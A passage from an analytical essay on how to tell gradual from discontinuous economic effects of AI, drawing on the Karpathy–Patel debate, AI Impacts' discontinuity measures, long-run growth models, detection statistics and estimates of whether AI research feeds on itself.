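Replacing a worker might also require less reorganisation than giving that worker a new tool. A system that could take over a whole job, with the same instructions and deadlines, would resemble the first electric motors, which factories used to turn their existing shafts. Factory owners gained little from this because power was a small part of their costs. Wages are a much larger part of most firms' costs, so AI could matter a great deal even before firms reorganised around it.

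## Telling gradual from discontinuous effects

Computers changed how people live without raising the growth rate for long, and Andrej Karpathy expects AI to do the same. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he had looked for signs of the computer and the iPhone in the GDP figures and found only the same exponential curve. Each technology spreads so slowly that its effects average out. He thinks AI will spread slowly too, and that growth will stay at about 2 per cent a year.

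Patel replied that a true AGI would differ from earlier inventions "because it's labor itself". He can imagine growth of 20 per cent, because billions of extra minds could start companies and invent things, as billions of extra people would. Karpathy answered that computers had already taken over a great deal of labour, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump without historical precedent.

They also disagree about what the trend is. Karpathy means the last two or three centuries, when he thinks growth stayed roughly constant. Patel starts much earlier, when growth was almost zero, and follows its rise to about 0.02 per cent a year after farming began and 2 per cent now. Another tenfold rise, to 20 per cent, would be a sharp break from the recent record but would continue the longer pattern of accelerating growth. On that longer view, it would be more surprising if growth stayed at 2 per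 cent for another thousand years.

Patel cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, which he says raised growth from 0.2 to 2 per cent without any single key invention. Karpathy distrusts the early records. The British figures partly support both of them, since growth in Britain accelerated, but over most of a century.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects that Karpathy is denying any acceleration. He points out that the Industrial Revolution came thousands of years after farming, and the information age only hundreds of years after that. Lists like this are weak evidence of acceleration because people remember recent milestones in more detail than old ones, so someone in 1700 could also have listed milestones that seemed to come faster towards their own time.

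### Four meanings of discontinuity

People use "discontinuity" for at least four different things:

- A *jump in level* is a level effect that arrives suddenly.
- A *change in growth rate* is a growth effect, such as a lasting rise from 2 to 10 per cent a year.
- A *jump in capability* is a sudden improvement in what a technology can do, whether or not anyone uses it.
- A *sudden social effect* is an abrupt change in people's jobs, health or power over each other.

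Any of these can happen without the others. By one estimate, nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they hardly affected economic output. Penicillin cured syphilis, but American deaths from the disease kept falling with no sudden drop.

Change can also be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes this distinction and notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a curve that keeps getting steeper. On such a curve, growth could become very fast without departing from the existing trend.

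### Jumps measured in years of progress

The estimate for nuclear weapons comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies by a research group that studies the future of AI. It measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived:

years early = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years it puts a technology ahead of its previous trend. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead. AI Impacts counts ten years as a substantial discontinuity and a hundred as a large one.

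The researchers examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a large discontinuity. They had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain one, so large jumps must be rarer in technology generally. Two famous advances in AI did not qualify. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend covered only two years of competitions. The best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

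Whether a change counts as discontinuous can depend heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate had been rising. The same problem arises in Karpathy and Patel's discussion of GDP.

It also takes time to tell a jump in level from a change in growth rate, because both begin with one surprisingly high figure. AI Impacts usually waits for two such figures in a row before it counts a new trend. Book production eventually met this kind of test, going from doubling every 104 years before the printing press to every 43 years after it.

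### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output. In a *slow takeoff*, as AI Impacts quotes him, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than Karpathy expects.

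A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how sudden a slow takeoff could be. Suppose AI can completely replace people and its output triples every year. The table keeps human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
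| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. So this counts as slow, even though AI goes from 1 per cent of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years. AI grows steadily throughout, but its growth has no visible effect on total output until AI is already large.

AI Impacts also looked for times when the economy doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It singles out a period between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, for which estimates of output are little more than guesses.

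### Growth over thousands of years

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks economic history contains a few distinct periods of steady growth. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three *growth modes*: hunting, farming and industry. Output rose by a factor of a few hundred during each mode, and grew about a hundred times faster in each than in the one before. If output now doubles every 20 years, a new mode a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks.

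Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode, and two transitions are very few to generalise from. In his model, the Industrial Revolution was smoother than the transition to farming because industry complemented farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting. By the same reasoning, AI that replaced workers would cause a sharper change than AI that complemented them.

David Roodman, in work published by Open Philanthropy in 2020, instead fitted one continuously accelerating curve. The curve rests on the same feedback between output and ideas as Besiroglu's argument. If output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and so on, the doubling times add up to 40 years, at which point output would be infinite. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047. He takes this as a sign that growth may be less stable than it looks, not as a forecast. Growth in rich countries has slowed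 since the 1960s, but Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to support such a curve. Estimates of output before about 1500 rest largely on guesses about population. Without reliable estimates, it is hard to tell steady acceleration from thousands of years of slow, uneven growth followed by a single Industrial Revolution. *A note on historical economic growth* treats only one claim as undisputed, that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it.

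The dispute affects how much we can learn from today's ordinary growth. A century of growth at about 2 per cent is evidence against the theory that growth accelerates continuously. But if growth moves between modes, we can infer little from a long steady period about when the next mode might begin. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also considers an "ignorance perspective", in which people who trust neither explanation should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands.

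### Tests for breaks and singularities

With better data, economists can use a *structural-break test*, as Fernald did to date the productivity surge of the 1990s. The test splits a series at each possible date in turn, measures how much better two separate averages or trends fit than one, and picks the date with the largest improvement. Some date will always look best, even if only by chance, so the improvement has to pass a higher threshold than if the researcher had chosen the date in advance.

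*The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) assumed that an "AI era" began in 2021. But the test found a significant break in the correlation between American spending on information technology and GDP in mid-2014, which is too early for AI to explain most of it. The best-fitting date for a break in electricity use by Irish data centres was the start of 2021, but with only 39 observations, the improvement in fit was too small to rule out chance.

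William Nordhaus proposed different tests in 2021, based on what would have to happen before growth accelerates. If machines can easily replace people and keep getting cheaper, the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100 per cent. Capital should also grow faster than output, computing should make up a growing share of that capital, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that he thought any singularity was probably about a century away.

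His tests used data from before today's language models, and later theory suggests that he may have left out an important input. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which using AI produces data that improve the AI. In this model, accumulating either data or machines alone gives only finite growth, but accumulating both can make output grow without limit in a finite time. An updated test would therefore also need to measure whether firms that use AI more get better results from the same machines.

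### How long a change takes to detect

A small change in growth is hard to see because growth varies from year to year. In the United States it typically differs from its average by about 2 percentage points. An average over *n* years varies less, by about 2/√n. A common rule is to accept a change only when it is at least twice this size, which gives

years needed = (2 × 2 / rise in growth)²

The table starts from average growth of 2 per cent.

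| New average growth | Example | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | Upper end of Acemoglu's estimate | 1,600 |
| 2.7% | Aghion and Bunel's estimate | 33 |
| 3% | | 16 |
| 4% | | 4 |
| 7% | Output doubles in a decade | 1 |
| 10% | | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that we know the old average exactly and know when the change began. Even then, the rule would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 3 per cent after 16 years, and reaching an 80 per cent chance would take about twice as long. If firms first divert workers to reorganisation, as in the productivity J-curve, detection would take even longer.

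Economists will therefore not need sophisticated statistics to notice explosive growth, but they may never be able to confirm a small effect from national figures alone. Ordinary growth today is good evidence that an explosion has not started, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. In the table of tripling AI output, growth was only 2 per cent three years before it reached 50 per cent.

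The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar calculation in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. Adding 10 million AI workers to an American workforce of 160 million would raise output by about 4 per cent, and doubling the workforce would raise it by about 50 per cent. If the number of AI workers quadrupled every year, it would grow from 100,000, too few to detect in GDP, to more than 100 million in five years.

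### What the indicators should show

Output may respond late, so it helps to look at what should change first. The table compares a gradual effect, in which growth stays within about a percentage point of its past average, with a lasting break in the growth rate.

| Indicator | Gradual effect | Break in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly | Rises for years in many fields |
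| Lag from discovery to use | Shortens mainly in software | Shortens in medicine, energy and manufacturing too |
| Total factor productivity | Grows at close to past rates | Grows faster than in any earlier decade |
| Investment | Rises, then levels off as a share of output | Keeps rising as a share of output |
| Share of valuable advances that need new concepts | Rises as known ideas run out | Stays low |

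The last row assumes that AI only recombines ideas. A break in growth would then require a large supply of useful advances that need no new concept. If AI could also originate concepts, growth could take off no matter what share of useful advances required them.

The best estimate is still that research productivity across the American economy halves about every thirteen years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that, within AI, the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, while research effort has roughly tripled each year. Since efficiency has kept improving at the same rate while effort has tripled annually, research productivity, as Bloom and his colleagues define it, has been falling by about two-thirds a year. AI has advanced quickly because companies have enormously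 increased their research effort, not because ideas have become easier to find.

No one seems to measure the lag from discovery to use regularly, but firms' answers about productivity give some indication of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and his co-authors. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. That is a little under half a point a year, which by the rule above would take about 70 years to detect in national figures. So far, AI's measured contribution to GDP is small compared with its performance in tests, which fits the gradual prediction for both the lag and total factor productivity.

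Investment looks very different. The world's computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every seven months. But much of AI companies' spending is funded by investors rather than customers, so the boom is better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI has achieved. Local opposition could also limit the boom. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

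Nobody appears to track the share of advances that need new concepts. Estimating it would require experts to classify a large sample of innovations, and they disagree even about famous cases such as CRISPR.

### The capability trend

The clearest change so far is in what AI systems can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Its figures from September 2026 put the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and has been fairly steady since. This was not a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which would require ten years of progress at once, or about 80 points at the earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

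METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every three to four months in more recent estimates. But METR no longer trusts its measurements above 16 hours, because its tests contain too few tasks that long. It could therefore miss an acceleration in the most capable models.

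Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is speeding up AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that doubling the computing used in training adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of the methods adds the same. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, and efficiency about threefold. Together these would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has risen. Growth in computing and efficiency is therefore enough to explain the trend without any further effect from AI, though AI may be part of the reason that efficiency keeps improving.

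Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI does help. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In another comparison, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. But the index has shown no rise to match the eightfold rise in code. This closely resembles the results of studies of software firms, which found that much of the gain does not reach the final product.

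### Whether AI's progress feeds on itself

A sudden change in growth is most plausible if better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to make progress accelerate even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. The condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The *return to research* is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
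- The *effect of efficiency on capability* is about 6.5 index points for each unit of growth in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale.
- The *effect of capability on research* is the proportion by which one more index point raises research effort.

The condition holds if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. The estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 found no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a little under 0.6, and the condition requires more than 1. At that level, AI speeds up its own progress, but the effect fades unless companies keep adding resources.

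The estimate of 9 per cent is probably too high for the period as a whole, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and programming is only part of research. It may still be too low for the newest models, since each extra point seems to help more than earlier ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, as another estimate is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But effort has probably grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again.

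Two of the nine economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which higher output funds more research. In their simulation, based on trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other research sectors. The two results are compatible because Cunningham's team estimates the loop's current strength, while Davidson's team models what would happen if AI did far more of the research.

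An acceleration could also stay within AI research. AI might become extremely good at tasks that computers can check, such as making programs run faster, while improving slowly at tasks such as running a hospital. Benchmark scores would rise sharply while GDP hardly moved. The acceleration might also end quickly if AI could improve only some of the steps in training a model, because the other steps would limit progress. Its early months would look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

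### Signs of recombination and of conceptual invention

Even a clear break in growth would not show whether AI had recombined known ideas or produced new concepts, because large jumps have come from both. In 1986 physicists found a copper compound containing lanthanum that conducted electricity without resistance at a record high temperature. The next year another team replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and set a new record, which by AI Impacts' measure came 140 years ahead of the previous trend. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Swapping one element for a similar one needed no new concept, and physicists still disagree about why these materials work. Nuclear weapons produced a much larger jump and did depend on new physics.

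A better sign is whether experts could have asked for the result in advance. Every few years, they could list the problems they most want solved and what would count as a solution. If AI was mostly recombining ideas, the most useful advances of the next decade should match problems on the list. If many of those advances instead answered questions nobody had thought to ask, and researchers used the terms they introduced to pose further questions, that would point to conceptual invention. The lists would need some detail, because an entry such as "cure cancer" would match too many different advances.

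The fields where AI helps most are a less reliable sign. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, than in work that takes many, such as designing a new kind of network. Recombination would produce that pattern, but so might an AI system that could invent concepts, if it had learned mainly from problems with checkable answers.

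How long the gains last may be more informative. If AI depends on people for concepts, its contribution to a field should rise after people introduce a new one and fade as AI works through the consequences. Fields without new concepts from people should slow first. If AI supplies its own concepts, progress should continue even where people have stopped contributing ideas. This comparison would take years, and a field could also slow because of funding or regulation.

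Checking for any of these signs requires a record of who contributed what. Laboratories could keep the instructions they gave an AI system, the ideas it proposed and the ideas people rejected. Without such records, the doubts about Claude's share in the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture will recur with other results.
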